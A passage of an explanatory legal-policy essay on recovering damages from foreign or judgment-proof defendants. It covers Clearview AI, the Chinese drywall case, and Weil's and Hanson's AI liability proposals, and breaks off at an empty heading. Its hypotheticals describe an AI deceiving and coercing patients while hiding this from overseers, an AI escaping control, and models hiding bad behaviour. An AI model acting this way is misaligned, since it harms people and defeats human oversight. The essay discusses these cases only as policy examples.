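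| France | 17 October 2022 | €20m | Stop collecting data on people in France without a legal basis and delete it |
| France | 13 April 2023 | €5.2m | None; this was a penalty for not complying with the 2022 order |
| Netherlands | 16 May 2024 | €30.5m | Four orders that effectively require Clearview to stop its current operations in the EU |

The fines in euros add up to €95.7 million. The Dutch authority also threatened up to €5.1 million more if Clearview disobeyed its orders.

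Clearview denied that European law applied to it. Its chief executive at the time, Hoan Ton-That, told Biometric Update (2022) that the company had no place of business or customers in Greece or the EU, and that nobody had ever used its product in Greece. Ton-That responded similarly to the French fine, and the company told the Dutch authority that it served only intelligence and investigation services outside the EU, according to Fortune (2024). This defense is legally weak, because the GDPR can apply to a company that monitors people in Europe without selling anything there, but fines are hard to collect from a company with no business in Europe. Clearview called the Dutch decision unlawful and "unenforceable" in a statement to Tech Monitor.

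So far the company seems to have been right about enforcement. SecurityWeek reported in May 2023 that Clearview had not paid the French fine. *Dutch DPA Fines Clearview AI €30.5 Million for Illegal Data Collection* (Werner, 2024), a company blog post with a later update, says Clearview had not paid the Dutch fine by mid-2025 either.

Clearview barely took part in either case. The French authority summoned it to a hearing in 2022, but nobody appeared on its behalf, according to the CNIL's decision (2022). In the Netherlands it never filed an objection and so lost its right to appeal, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million and may impose penalties*. A company with assets in the Netherlands would be unlikely to give up an appeal against a €30.5 million fine, so Clearview apparently had none there.

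The Dutch authority also warned Dutch organisations that they could face penalties for using Clearview. But the warning posed little threat to Clearview, whose customers were American.

The authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said it would investigate whether it could also fine Clearview's managers personally. He said directors are liable if they know that their company is breaking the GDPR, have the authority to stop it and choose not to. A personal fine might worry a director who owns a house in Europe or hopes to work there, but it would be no easier to collect than a fine on the company if the director lives and keeps all their assets in New York.

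### The British appeals

Clearview did contest the British fine, and initially won. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal held that the ICO had no jurisdiction. 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* explains that the tribunal found Clearview's activities to be within the law's territorial reach but outside its subject matter, because Clearview was serving foreign law enforcement and government agencies.

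In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal accepted three of the ICO's four grounds of appeal. It found that Clearview's work related to monitoring British residents' behaviour, and that serving foreign police forces did not exempt a private company. It sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to consider Clearview's remaining objections to the fine. But that December it let Clearview take the question of jurisdiction to the Court of Appeal, which scheduled three days of argument from 19 October 2026 (Crane, 2026, *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*, and other reports). No judgment had appeared in the news by the start of December 2026.

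*Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes three questions before the court. The first is whether Clearview itself monitors people in Britain, which would be enough for the ICO to win. If it does not, the court must decide whether Clearview's work relates to its customers' monitoring, and then whether that work is exempt because the customers are foreign states. Privacy International, a charity supporting the ICO, argues that only governments can claim this exemption. A ruling that Clearview is exempt could help any foreign company, including an AI developer, that handles British people's data only for foreign governments.

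Clearview has also argued that an order to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). If so, the order would be a much greater threat than the £7.5 million fine. But even if the ICO wins every remaining stage of the case, it will still have to enforce both against a company in New York.

### The American class action

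Americans began suing Clearview after *The New York Times* exposed its methods in January 2020. A federal court in Illinois took charge of eleven proposed class actions. The claimants sued Clearview, its founders Ton-That and Richard Schwartz, an alleged shell company, and the department store chain Macy's, which had been a Clearview customer.

Their strongest claims relied on Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which generally requires private companies to get people's written consent before scanning their faces. A person whose face is scanned without consent can claim $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally, without proving financial loss. The court can also order the company to stop.

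Clearview's estimated value in January 2024 was $225 million. Owing $1,000 each to 225,000 people, fewer than 2 per cent of the state's population, would have used up that entire value. Clearview was therefore judgment-proof even at home, where courts could enforce every order against it.

This is why the settlement offered claimants a share in the company's value instead of cash. Talks in 2022 failed because the claimants wanted a large immediate payment and Clearview said it could not afford one. The mediator, retired federal judge Wayne Andersen, agreed that the company could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions. If the claimants had won at trial, they might have bankrupted Clearview and, after sharing its assets with other creditors, recovered only a small fraction of what they were owed.

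Under the deal they reached instead, the claimants would receive the value of a 23 per cent stake if Clearview sold shares to the public, merged or was sold. That stake was worth about $51.75 million at the January 2024 valuation. If none of these happened, a court-appointed settlement master could sell the claimants' rights to an investor. Until 30 September 2027, the master could also choose a cash payment equal to 17 per cent of Clearview's revenue since the court's approval. Each claimant from Illinois would get ten shares of the proceeds, each claimant from California, New York or Virginia five, and each claimant from elsewhere in the United States one.

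The court approved the settlement in March 2025 over 16 objections. Two class members appealed, and a bipartisan group of states supported them. *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that the states called the deal unfair because it did not stop Clearview from using people's faces. At the least, they wanted everyone in the country to be able to opt out. The objectors' lawyers at Public Citizen added that claimants might receive nothing, and that the deal in effect made them endorse the activity they were suing over, since their payout would grow as Clearview sold more searches.

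The appeals court accepted both the uncertain payment and the lack of an order to stop. Getting an order would probably have required a trial, which could have used up Clearview's money. An earlier settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union had also barred Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless it complied with the Illinois law.

Even so, on 13 July 2026 the court cancelled the approval because nobody had negotiated on behalf of the people who would get only one share. It also saw a possible warning sign in the fact that the lead lawyers had replaced all eight original class representatives, who had refused to agree to the deal. The case went back to the lower court more than six years after the first suits, and nobody had yet received money from the settlement.

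The objectors were right that the deal would have done little to change Clearview's behaviour. It would have cost the founders and investors nearly a quarter of the company's value, a serious penalty for what Clearview had already done. But they would have owed the same percentage however many more faces the company collected. Insurance might have provided cash without making the victims' compensation depend on the company's success, but neither the Illinois law nor the GDPR requires a company to carry it.

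Facebook settled claims under the same Illinois law for $650 million in cash, and TikTok for $92 million. These amounts partly reflect how many people sued and how strong their claims were, not only the companies' ability to pay. Still, American claimants obtained a large payment from TikTok even though a Chinese company, ByteDance, owned it at the time. TikTok had a valuable business in the United States, while Clearview had its headquarters there but little money.

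### What private claimants in Europe could have collected

The GDPR gives people a right to compensation and lets them sue in the country where they live. If 10,000 people in France had sued Clearview in Paris and won €1,000 each, they would have held a €10 million judgment against a company with no known property in France. Clearview could have ignored the court as it ignored the French regulator.

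People who won compensation abroad and took the judgment to New York would have one advantage over the regulator, because a New York court can order the company to pay them. American courts traditionally refuse to collect other countries' fines and taxes, and the model statutes on foreign judgments that most states have adopted exclude both.

First, though, the New York court would ask whether the French court had a proper basis for jurisdiction over Clearview. A company with a French office, or one that had defended the case in Paris, would find it hard to object. Clearview could argue that it had no office or customers in France and had only copied photographs from the internet. The claimants might well lose on this point, unless a treaty on judgments settled it in their favour.

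The French claimants could avoid the problem by suing in New York from the start, much as families from Lebanon and Canada have sued OpenAI in California. The court would clearly have jurisdiction, but the claimants would need a law that made Clearview liable. The Illinois law would not help people with no connection to Illinois. Americans outside the four favoured states had claimed only that Clearview unfairly enriched itself at their expense, and the appeals court called that claim speculative. The claimants could ask the court to apply the GDPR, but Clearview would certainly fight this.

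Even a claimant who got past these obstacles would find that Clearview had little money. The European penalties, including the British fine, total a little over €100 million, about half of the company's estimated value in January 2024. European regulators could not have collected that sum quickly even if Clearview had been based in Paris.

The American claimants got further than the European regulators mainly because they sued Clearview where it was based, not because they relied on liability instead of regulation. Clearview has obeyed regulation at home too. When states such as California and Virginia passed new privacy laws, it let their residents opt out or stopped doing business there, according to the opinion on FindLaw.

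Most frontier developers sell in Europe, so European courts and regulators can reach them more easily than they can reach Clearview. The closest parallel to Clearview would be a developer that sold only at home, or only to its own government, while its models harmed people in Europe. A private judgment against such a developer would be somewhat easier to get recognized abroad than a fine, but it might be worth no more in practice unless the court could put pressure on the developer through another part of its business.

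## The Chinese drywall litigation and how courts reach absent companies

In 2014 an American judge, Eldon Fallon, used that kind of pressure against Taishan Gypsum, a Chinese manufacturer that had sold defective wallboard to Americans and refused to pay for the damage. He barred Taishan and its affiliates from doing business in the United States. Taishan returned to court seven months later and agreed in 2019 to pay homeowners $248 million, after many of them had waited ten years.

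### Taishan stays away

Between 2004 and 2006, a building boom in Florida and repairs after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita left American builders short of drywall, the plasterboard used for interior walls. Importers bought more from China. Some of this board contained too much sulphur and gave off foul-smelling gases that corroded wiring and made refrigerators and air conditioners fail. Homeowners sued manufacturers, importers and builders, and in June 2009 a judicial panel sent all the federal cases to Judge Fallon in New Orleans.

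Taishan received the first legal papers in May 2009. Three days later it told its state-owned parent, CNBM Group, that it had shipped more than 70 million square feet of drywall to the United States and was "not inclined to respond to the lawsuit". Fallon's April 2017 order quotes this and other internal company records.

When a defendant does not answer, a court can give a default judgment without a contested trial. Fallon first heard evidence about seven homes, and in May 2010 he ordered Taishan to pay their owners $2.6 million. Taishan appealed on the last possible day, arguing for the first time that an American court had no power over it.

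Settling that question took four years. Lawyers questioned Taishan's staff in Hong Kong in 2011, but the interpreters argued so much that Fallon could understand little of the transcripts. He flew there in 2012 to supervise a second round of questioning, as he recalled at a March 2015 hearing. He then ruled against Taishan, and two panels of the federal appeals court upheld his decision in 2014. Taishan dismissed its lawyers and still paid nothing.

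The homeowners' next step was a hearing where Taishan would have to answer questions about its assets. CNBM Group's board voted 11 to 0 to approve Taishan's decision not to attend. Ten days before the hearing, the group told its subsidiaries to stop depositing money in New York banks. A month later, an executive assured the board that no American ruling could affect its assets in China.

### The ban and Taishan's return

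Nobody from Taishan attended the hearing on 17 July 2014. Fallon held the company in contempt of court for disobeying a court order. He imposed a $40,000 penalty and $15,000 in lawyers' fees, and barred Taishan and its affiliates from American business until Taishan took part in the case. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that a company that broke the ban would owe 25 per cent of its profits for that year. *US judge holds Chinese firm in contempt over drywall* (He, 2014) adds that the order went to the Commerce Secretary, the Attorney General and the chair of a Senate committee.

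The ban mattered more than the fine because CNBM Group had other business in America. The homeowners' lawyers found affiliates buying timber in Oregon and using the local courts to recover money. One affiliate, China National Building Materials Import & Export, was demanding that a log-handling company repay a $3.55 million loan, according to Oregon Business' *Legal battle continues between Oregon timber operator and Chinese enterprise*.

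In September 2014 Fallon allowed the homeowners to sue as a class. At the February 2015 hearing on their damages, a lawyer for one of Taishan's affiliates appeared and asked for more time. Taishan itself returned that month. Its new lawyer blamed its absence on fear of an unfamiliar legal system, but Fallon was not persuaded because the company had previously had a very good law firm. In March 2015 Taishan paid the $2.6 million with interest, nearly five years after the judgment.

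It is hard to know how much of this was due to the ban. The homeowners were by then claiming $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion from Taishan and its affiliates, and if the companies had stayed out of court, nobody would have disputed the amount. But a large judgment threatens a company only if it has something to lose abroad. The claim and the ban both put the group's foreign business at risk, so both probably contributed.

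Fallon never made clear which profits the 25 per cent penalty applied to. The written order referred to a company's profits for the year, but at the 2015 hearing he described the penalty as a share of what the company earned by breaking the ban. For an affiliate with $500 million in profit, $1 million of it from America, the penalty would be $125 million on the first reading and $250,000 on the second. His order after that hearing left open whether anyone owed the penalty.

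### Two settlements

After Taishan returned to the case, the parties spent four more years arguing over which of its affiliates could be sued over the drywall. In 2016 Fallon dismissed CNBM Group because the Chinese state owned it and it had not itself made or sold drywall in the United States. The order on its immunity describes the group as the strategic centre of the whole business. Fallon later held that he had jurisdiction over three companies in the ownership chain between the group and Taishan, and they were appealing when the parties settled.

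The other main manufacturer, the German company Knauf, had sold drywall made by its Chinese subsidiary. Knauf came to court in July 2009, lost a test case over one family's home, and began repairing about 50 other homes in a pilot program. It also wrote to CNBM Group in 2009, urging it to respond to the lawsuits. The dates and sums below come from Fallon's January 2020 order and from the list of rulings in the *MDL* at the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana.

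| | Knauf | Taishan |
|---|---|---|
| First took part | July 2009 | June 2010; left in 2014 and returned in February 2015 |
| Settlement | December 2011 | 2019 |
| Final court approval | February 2013 | January 2020 |
| Value | About $1.1 billion | $248 million |
| What homeowners received | Full repairs or cash | Cash towards repairs |
| Lawyers' fees | Paid by Knauf on top | Taken out of the $248 million |

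The totals are not directly comparable because the two companies' drywall was in different numbers of homes. But several homeowners objected that they would receive far less than Knauf's victims. Before legal fees, Taishan's settlement averaged about $63,000 for each of the 3,948 known claimants, while repairing the home in Knauf's test case cost about $137,000. Fallon accepted that the money would not repair every home. He approved the deal because Taishan had few or no assets in the United States, and homeowners who won more at trial might never collect it. Taishan had to pay in instalments, starting with $24.8 million within 30 days of approval, according to Stoll Berne's *Chinese Drywall Class Action Settled for $248 Million*.

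Knauf had more reason to cooperate from the start. It sold building products around the world, and its group made insulation in Indiana, so it had property and customers within reach of American courts.

During the delay, some of Taishan's victims lived in tents in their gardens, Fallon said in 2015. They could not move away because their insurers had threatened to cancel their fire cover if they abandoned their houses. Some homeowners received money sooner from American suppliers and builders and those companies' insurers, under settlements that Fallon approved in 2013. The EU's product liability directive similarly gives victims a substitute defendant nearby.

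### When an American court has power over a foreign company

The deciding issue in Taishan's appeal was personal jurisdiction, a court's power over a particular defendant. A company based elsewhere can usually be sued in a state's courts only if it has deliberately done business there and the claim is connected with that business.

In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered how much business a foreign company must do in a state before that state's courts have jurisdiction over it. A worker in New Jersey had lost four fingers in a metal-cutting machine made in England. The manufacturer's distributor sold throughout the United States, but at most four of the manufacturer's machines had reached New Jersey. Six of the nine justices found that New Jersey had no jurisdiction. Four of them said the manufacturer must have targeted New Jersey itself, not just the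 American market in general. The other two said only that an isolated sale was too little under existing law. Lower courts often follow these two justices' narrower view.

*Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021) is more helpful to victims. Ford faced lawsuits in Montana and Minnesota over accidents there, but it had originally sold both cars in other states. It argued that its business in Montana and Minnesota had not caused the accidents. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument. A claim must "arise out of or relate to" what the company does in the state, and Ford advertised, sold and repaired the same models in both places. The court did not address internet sales.

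Taishan's position was much closer to Ford's than to the English manufacturer's. It had no operations in the United States, but it repeatedly made drywall to order for an American distributor, according to Orrick's *Court Finds Personal Jurisdiction Over Chinese Drywall Manufacturer Due to Repeated Sales* (2014). Orrick is a law firm that represented CNBM companies in the litigation. The appeals court's opinion by Elrod (2014) concerned drywall that reached Virginia homes through a Virginia distributor. The opinion applied a cautious test, "stream-of-commerce plus", which 600 Camp's *Personal Jurisdiction* explains. Under this test, a court has jurisdiction over a manufacturer only if the manufacturer did something aimed at the state, beyond releasing goods that might end up there.

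Suppose the wrecked factory is in Ohio and a developer in Abu Dhabi supplied the AI agent. If the developer has thousands of paying users in Ohio and one of them started the agent, an Ohio court should have jurisdiction. If the user was in Texas instead, the factory's owner could rely on *Ford*, because the developer sells the same service in Ohio. A developer would rely on *Nicastro* if it had only a few customers in Ohio, or if it blocked American users but a worm started by a customer elsewhere spread to Ohio. A developer that put its model online for anyone to download could also argue that it never targeted Ohio, even if thousands of people there used the model.

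Congress could close part of this gap. Under federal court rules, a plaintiff suing under federal law can rely on a foreign company's dealings with the whole country if no single state has jurisdiction. An ordinary negligence claim does not qualify because it is based on state law. The federal claim in the AI LEAD Act would qualify, so a foreign developer could no longer avoid jurisdiction by having a few customers in each of many states.

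### Taking the judgment abroad

An American court with jurisdiction over the developer can give the factory's owner a valid judgment. If the developer's money is abroad, the owner must then persuade a court there to recognize and enforce it. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 is the main attempt at a worldwide system for this. It took effect in 2023 between Ukraine and the EU countries except Denmark, and Uruguay and Britain joined later. The United States signed it in 2022 but has not ratified it, and China has not signed.

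The convention helps accident victims less than its name suggests. A member must enforce another member's judgment only if the case had one of several listed connections with the country where the court sat. For death, physical injury or damage to tangible property, one such connection is that the act directly causing the harm took place there, regardless of where the victim suffered the harm.

This could keep the owner of the German factory in the earlier example from collecting damages. Suppose a British developer trained the agent and ran it on servers in London. A German court would apply German law under the place-of-harm rule and might award full damages. But the developer could argue in a British court that it had acted only in Britain, so the convention did not require enforcement. The owner would have a better case if the developer's German branch had run the agent. A company also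 exposes itself to enforcement if it defends the case on its merits without objecting to jurisdiction, so a developer with no German assets has a reason to stay away, as Taishan did.

The convention also excludes several other kinds of AI harm, including defamation, privacy violations, most intellectual property disputes, and harm from the official activities of armed forces and police. Regulators cannot use it to collect fines like those Clearview has left unpaid in Europe. It also lets courts refuse to enforce any part of an award that exceeds the victim's actual loss. If a court awarded $100 million for damage and $400 million in punitive damages, the victim might collect only the $100 million.

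Countries can still enforce foreign judgments under their own law, but English law shows that this may help little. In the 1980s, Americans injured by asbestos won a default judgment of about $15 million in Texas against Cape Industries, an English company. Cape's strategy, much like Taishan's, was to stay away from the trial, and it worked when the English Court of Appeal refused to enforce the judgment in *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990). The court held that Cape had neither been present in the United States nor agreed to the Texas court's jurisdiction.

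The United States and China also rely on their own laws, and each has enforced some of the other's judgments. In 2009 a federal court in California enforced a Chinese judgment of about $6.5 million against Robinson, an American helicopter manufacturer, over a crash in China. A court in Wuhan cited that case in 2017 when it enforced a California judgment. But Robinson had earlier asked to have the dispute heard in China and agreed to accept the result. A Chinese court could treat a company that had always denied American jurisdiction differently. It can also refuse any foreign judgment that it considers contrary to China's sovereignty or public interest.

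### Laws that block enforcement

Governments sometimes forbid their courts to enforce certain foreign judgments. The United States did so for defamation in the SPEECH Act of 2010, after wealthy claimants sued American writers in London, where defamation claims were more likely to succeed. An American court cannot enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as much as American law does, or the defendant would also have lost under American law. The foreign court must also have had jurisdiction by American standards.

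The SPEECH Act would have been a serious obstacle for the Australian mayor whom ChatGPT falsely linked to a bribery scandal. If he had won in Australia, OpenAI could have used the Act to resist collection in California.

Other countries protect their companies in similar ways. A 1980 British law bars courts from enforcing foreign awards that multiply the victim's loss, such as the triple damages available in American competition cases. It also lets some defendants sue to recover what they paid beyond the actual loss. Companies need official permission to give a foreign court data stored in China, which could prevent a victim from getting a developer's training records. Rules from 2021 also let the Chinese government order companies not to comply with foreign laws it considers improper.

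A legislature could extend these laws to AI by barring enforcement of foreign judgments against the country's AI developers. The developers would be protected from those judgments at home but could still lose their property and customers in the victim's country.

### When losing the market is enough

The threat of a ban increases what a developer stands to lose by refusing to pay a judgment. In the earlier examples, it could lose no more than its reachable assets, *W*. If it would also lose a market worth *V* in future profits, it does better to pay any judgment smaller than *W + V*.

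Suppose a developer owes $2 billion and has $0.2 billion within reach of American courts. Without a ban, it would rather lose the $0.2 billion than pay. If its American business is worth $10 billion, a ban would make paying the full judgment cheaper than leaving. If that business is worth only $0.5 billion, the developer would pay at most $0.7 billion, the combined value of the business and the assets within reach. The threat of a ban also works only if paying restores access to the market, as it would have under Fallon's order.

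Taishan had almost nothing within the court's reach, but the ban also covered its affiliates, which raised *V*. The group's willingness to pay $248 million suggests that it valued its position outside China at least that highly, although the payment also ended ten years of litigation. An AI developer that belongs to a large technology company would be exposed in the same way if a court could bar the whole company. The court would first have to find that the related companies were responsible or had helped the developer break the order, and Taishan's affiliates contested this for years.

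A ban on an AI service would be harder to enforce than one on drywall, which has to pass through a port. Users could reach the service through a foreign connection, and a court might need separate orders against payment companies or app stores. The court would have even less leverage over a developer that gives its model away and earns nothing in the country. Some developers have no market in the country to lose. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, do not offer their services in mainland China, so a Chinese court would gain little leverage over them by threatening a ban.

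Whether a court can reach an absent developer also depends on the developer's government. Taishan did not have firm official support for refusing to take part in the lawsuit. The Chinese agency that supervises state-owned companies had urged CNBM Group in writing to make at least a limited response, according to the group's board minutes. A government that considered an AI developer essential to national security might instead compensate it for lost sales or forbid it to pay. It could also threaten to exclude the other country's companies in return, and the judge's own government might then press for a settlement that left the victims with little.

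## Gabriel Weil's proposal on catastrophic risk

The homeowners in the drywall case had a working court and a defendant that could afford to pay. Victims of a large enough AI catastrophe might have neither. If a model killed a million people and courts valued each life at $10 million, the developer would owe $10 trillion, far more than any developer could pay. A developer would also be judgment-proof if its model killed everyone, because nobody would be left to sue.

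Gabriel Weil wants developers to pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes combining strict liability, compulsory insurance and a new use of punitive damages. Weil was still presenting these measures together at Harvard in February 2026, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

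### What Weil would change

Weil proposes that the law treat training and deploying advanced models as abnormally dangerous, like keeping a tiger, so that developers would be strictly liable. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he explains why negligence is too narrow. When a driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a smaller car would have done. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether a developer had run the usual safety tests, but not whether it should have released such a poorly understood model at all. Under strict liability, the developer would have to consider that question itself, because it would pay for the harm even if it had run those tests.

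Ramakrishnan would rather extend negligence, which can work better against a judgment-proof developer. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) worries that strict liability could hurt the people it should protect by making insurance too expensive.

Weil thinks courts could adopt strict liability for AI themselves but probably won't, so Weil has turned to state legislatures. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, describes helping to design the Rhode Island bill that failed in 2025. The bill would have made a developer liable if its model did something that would be a tort for a human, and if neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. Because some torts require intent, which an AI system may not have, the bill let the jury presume the same state of mind that it would infer from a human's conduct, unless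 the developer proved otherwise. Rhode Island legislators introduced another AI liability bill, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), in February 2026. A New York bill on strict liability for injuries to non-users was in committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025).

The insurance requirement would grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. A regulator would estimate the worst harm the model could do and set the amount of cover. The developer could release the model only if it could buy affordable insurance or its investors put up enough money to cover the risk.

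In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes punitive damages to deal with harm too large to insure. Courts would award them after near misses, which are accidents small enough for the developer to pay for but that could easily have been far worse. Weil imagines an AI system that has to recruit patients for a trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining, and hides this from the humans in charge. A hundred patients fall ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm.

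The jury awards the patients $10 million in compensation. It also finds that the defendant created a 0.2 per cent risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion when it deployed the system. The expected loss is $2 billion, so each patient receives a further $20 million in punitive damages. This is far more than the patients need, and Weil suggests paying part of such awards into a fund for AI safety.

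### How to divide $80 billion

Human extinction is the extreme case. US regulatory agencies value a life at about $10 million, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of

8,000,000,000 × $10,000,000 × 0.000001 = $80 billion.

Existing law might not produce this figure. In almost every US state, relatives can sue for what they lost when someone died, but nobody can sue for what the dead person lost. Applied literally, this rule would set the damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero, because no relatives would survive it. Weil doubts that any court would apply it so literally, but he would like states to include the value of a life to the person living it when they calculate damages.

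The developer would pay the $80 billion through near-miss cases. Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each victim's share, *S*:

*S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)*

*N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, which is $80 billion in this example. *CP* is the victim's own loss, and *CT* is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. A victim whose loss is a tenth of *CT* starts with a tenth of *N*.

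The last term adjusts the share according to the kind of accident that occurred. *EP* is an elasticity that measures how much the catastrophic risk falls when the developer takes precautions against that kind of accident. If a precaution halves both the harm from such accidents and the catastrophic risk, the elasticity is 1. If it halves the harm but cuts the catastrophic risk by only a tenth, the elasticity is 0.2. *EA* is the average elasticity for all compensable harm.

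Suppose a model is expected to cause $100 million of compensable harm, half by deceiving people and half through simple mistakes such as misreading a test result. Preventing deception reduces the risk of extinction much more than preventing such mistakes does. The elasticities below are illustrative.

| Accident | Victims' loss | Elasticity | Weight (elasticity divided by the average, 0.5) | Punitive damages |
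|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | $10m | 0.9 | 1.8 | $14.4bn |
| Simple mistake | $10m | 0.1 | 0.2 | $1.6bn |

Five accidents of each kind would account for all $100 million of harm and all $80 billion. Without the weights, each accident would cost the developer $8 billion, giving it as much reason to stop its model from misreading test results as to find out why the model deceives people.

Weil's formula divides by expected harm, but Weil suggests that juries could instead estimate the harm the system has actually done, since the developer would presumably withdraw it after such a failure. This substitution works only if near misses are almost certain. If the model had a one-in-ten chance of causing one, a total award of $80 billion afterwards would mean an expected liability of only $8 billion. The jury would have to award $800 billion to raise the expected liability to $80 billion.

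### Hanson's "foom liability"

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a similar scheme in a blog post, *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than many people, and wanted a policy that would help a great deal if the risk was high and cost little if it was low. Hanson also combined strict liability with compulsory insurance, but used a simpler formula for damages:

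*D = (M + H) × F^k*

*H* is the victims' loss, and legislators would choose *M* and *F* in advance. The exponent *k* counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm: the system was improving itself, acting as an agent, able to do a wide range of tasks, deliberately deceptive, poorly monitored by its owner, changing greatly in its values, fighting its owner for control, or stealing other people's property.

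The system in the drug trial might meet four of these conditions: agency, broad abilities, deception and poor monitoring. If *M* were $10 million and *F* were 3, the developer would owe $20 million × 81, or $1.62 billion, which is close to the $2.01 billion in Weil's version. A fifth condition would triple the developer's bill to $4.86 billion.

Hanson wanted to leave judges and juries less discretion. Weil replies in the AXRP interview that they would still have plenty, because many of the conditions are matters of degree. The formula also gives all eight conditions the same weight, although some may be much better indicators of catastrophic risk than others. Weil would accept a fixed formula if someone found a good one whose inputs a jury could easily estimate.

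Hanson's version has the practical advantage that no jury has to estimate the chance of extinction. But legislators would need some view of that chance to choose *M* and *F*, and they would have to choose before seeing any accidents.

### Objections to near-miss damages

A dangerous model might give no warning before a catastrophe. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil, worried that the most capable systems would either behave well or do serious harm and get away with it. Weil answers that some would reveal themselves, for instance because they cared only about a narrow goal and didn't mind getting caught, or tried to seize control and failed. The proposal can work even if no near misses happen, as long as developers expect them and take precautions to avoid paying damages.

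Punitive damages for near misses can address catastrophic risk only if developers expect many near misses for each catastrophe. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages could address harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If that loss is $10 billion, the limit is $10 trillion, or a million deaths at $10 million each. With only ten near misses, the limit falls to $100 billion, or 10,000 deaths. Extinction would require eight million near misses per catastrophe, so a model with a one-in-a-million chance of causing it would have to produce eight near misses on average. Fewer would be enough if the developer could pay larger awards. If near misses are unlikely, Weil would consider requiring official approval for new models, as for new medicines.

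Developers could also concentrate on preventing the accidents that lead to lawsuits. Weil's formula discourages this up to a point. If a developer halves its compensable harm without reducing the risk of extinction, each remaining victim gets a larger share and the total stays at $80 billion. But a developer that eliminated near misses would pay nothing, even if the risk of extinction were unchanged. It might do this unintentionally, if training taught the model to hide bad behaviour until it could do more damage.

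Disagreement about probabilities is a problem at every stage. If one expert puts the chance of extinction at one in a million and another at one in a billion, the damages are $80 billion by the first estimate and $80 million by the second. Weil would have juries estimate what a reasonable developer should have believed when it released the model. Tests of the model could help by measuring whether it was capable of causing a particular catastrophe and how likely it was to try. Regulators would have to make similar estimates to decide how strict their rules should be, and would have to make them before any accident had provided new evidence.

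Weil also argues that large jury errors are tolerable as long as they are not biased in one direction, because developers respond to the average award. This argument is weaker when a developer cannot pay the highest awards. Suppose juries are equally likely to award $10 billion or $150 billion, which averages $80 billion. A developer with $50 billion in assets would expect to pay only $30 billion. If every jury awarded $80 billion, the developer would expect to pay all $50 billion.

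Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that such unpredictable awards would make developers more careful and suggests that developers might spend the money on lawyers instead. A developer may also not believe in the risk. Weil's example is Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Weil expects insurers to be more cautious than such a developer, which is one reason for making insurance compulsory.

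American law on punitive damages is the most immediate obstacle. Courts normally require malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove in most AI cases. The Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few awards significantly above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be acceptable. The punitive damages are 200 times compensation in the drug trial and 1,440 times compensation for deception in the table.

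Weil replies that punitive damages exist mainly to add deterrence when compensatory damages provide too little, which can happen even when no one was reckless. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made a related argument decades ago, for cases where some wrongdoers are never sued, and courts have not adopted it. Weil does not expect courts to accept his version either, and hopes for legislation instead. A statute would warn developers in advance, which might answer part of the constitutional objection, but it could not override the Constitution. Weil also admits that legislators who reform tort law almost always make it harder to sue.

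### Centrepiece or supplement

In May 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues described tort law's role in governing frontier AI as "important, albeit subsidiary". If they had to choose, they would probably prefer regulation to tort law. They point out that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harm because they consider such liability unfair. New legal rules also develop slowly, since most cases settle. Developers that wrongly believe their models are safe may release the most, because the threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter them. Because much of the benefit of AI goes to people other than its developers, strict liability could also discourage work that does more good than harm.

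Weil answered three months later that liability should be the main policy, with others covering what it misses. Legislators could settle the rules before the first case arises, and insurers could restrain overconfident developers. If AI has wide benefits, governments can subsidise those benefits directly and still make developers pay for harm. Weil's main argument is that nobody yet knows which rules would make advanced models safe. A regulator can require known precautions, but a developer that pays for all the harm it causes also has a reason to look for new ones.

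That argument is strongest for accidents that a developer can pay for. On catastrophes, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Weil's plan needs a regulator to assess each model, set the amount of insurance and block uninsured releases, and Weil accepts that this is partly regulation. Van der Merwe and colleagues think compulsory insurance might help too, though they doubt that insurers could handle such large and uncertain risks. The two sides still disagree about who should decide that a particular model is safe enough to release. Van der Merwe and colleagues would rely more on officials, while Weil would rely more on developers and insurers with their own money at stake.

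### Collecting near-miss damages abroad

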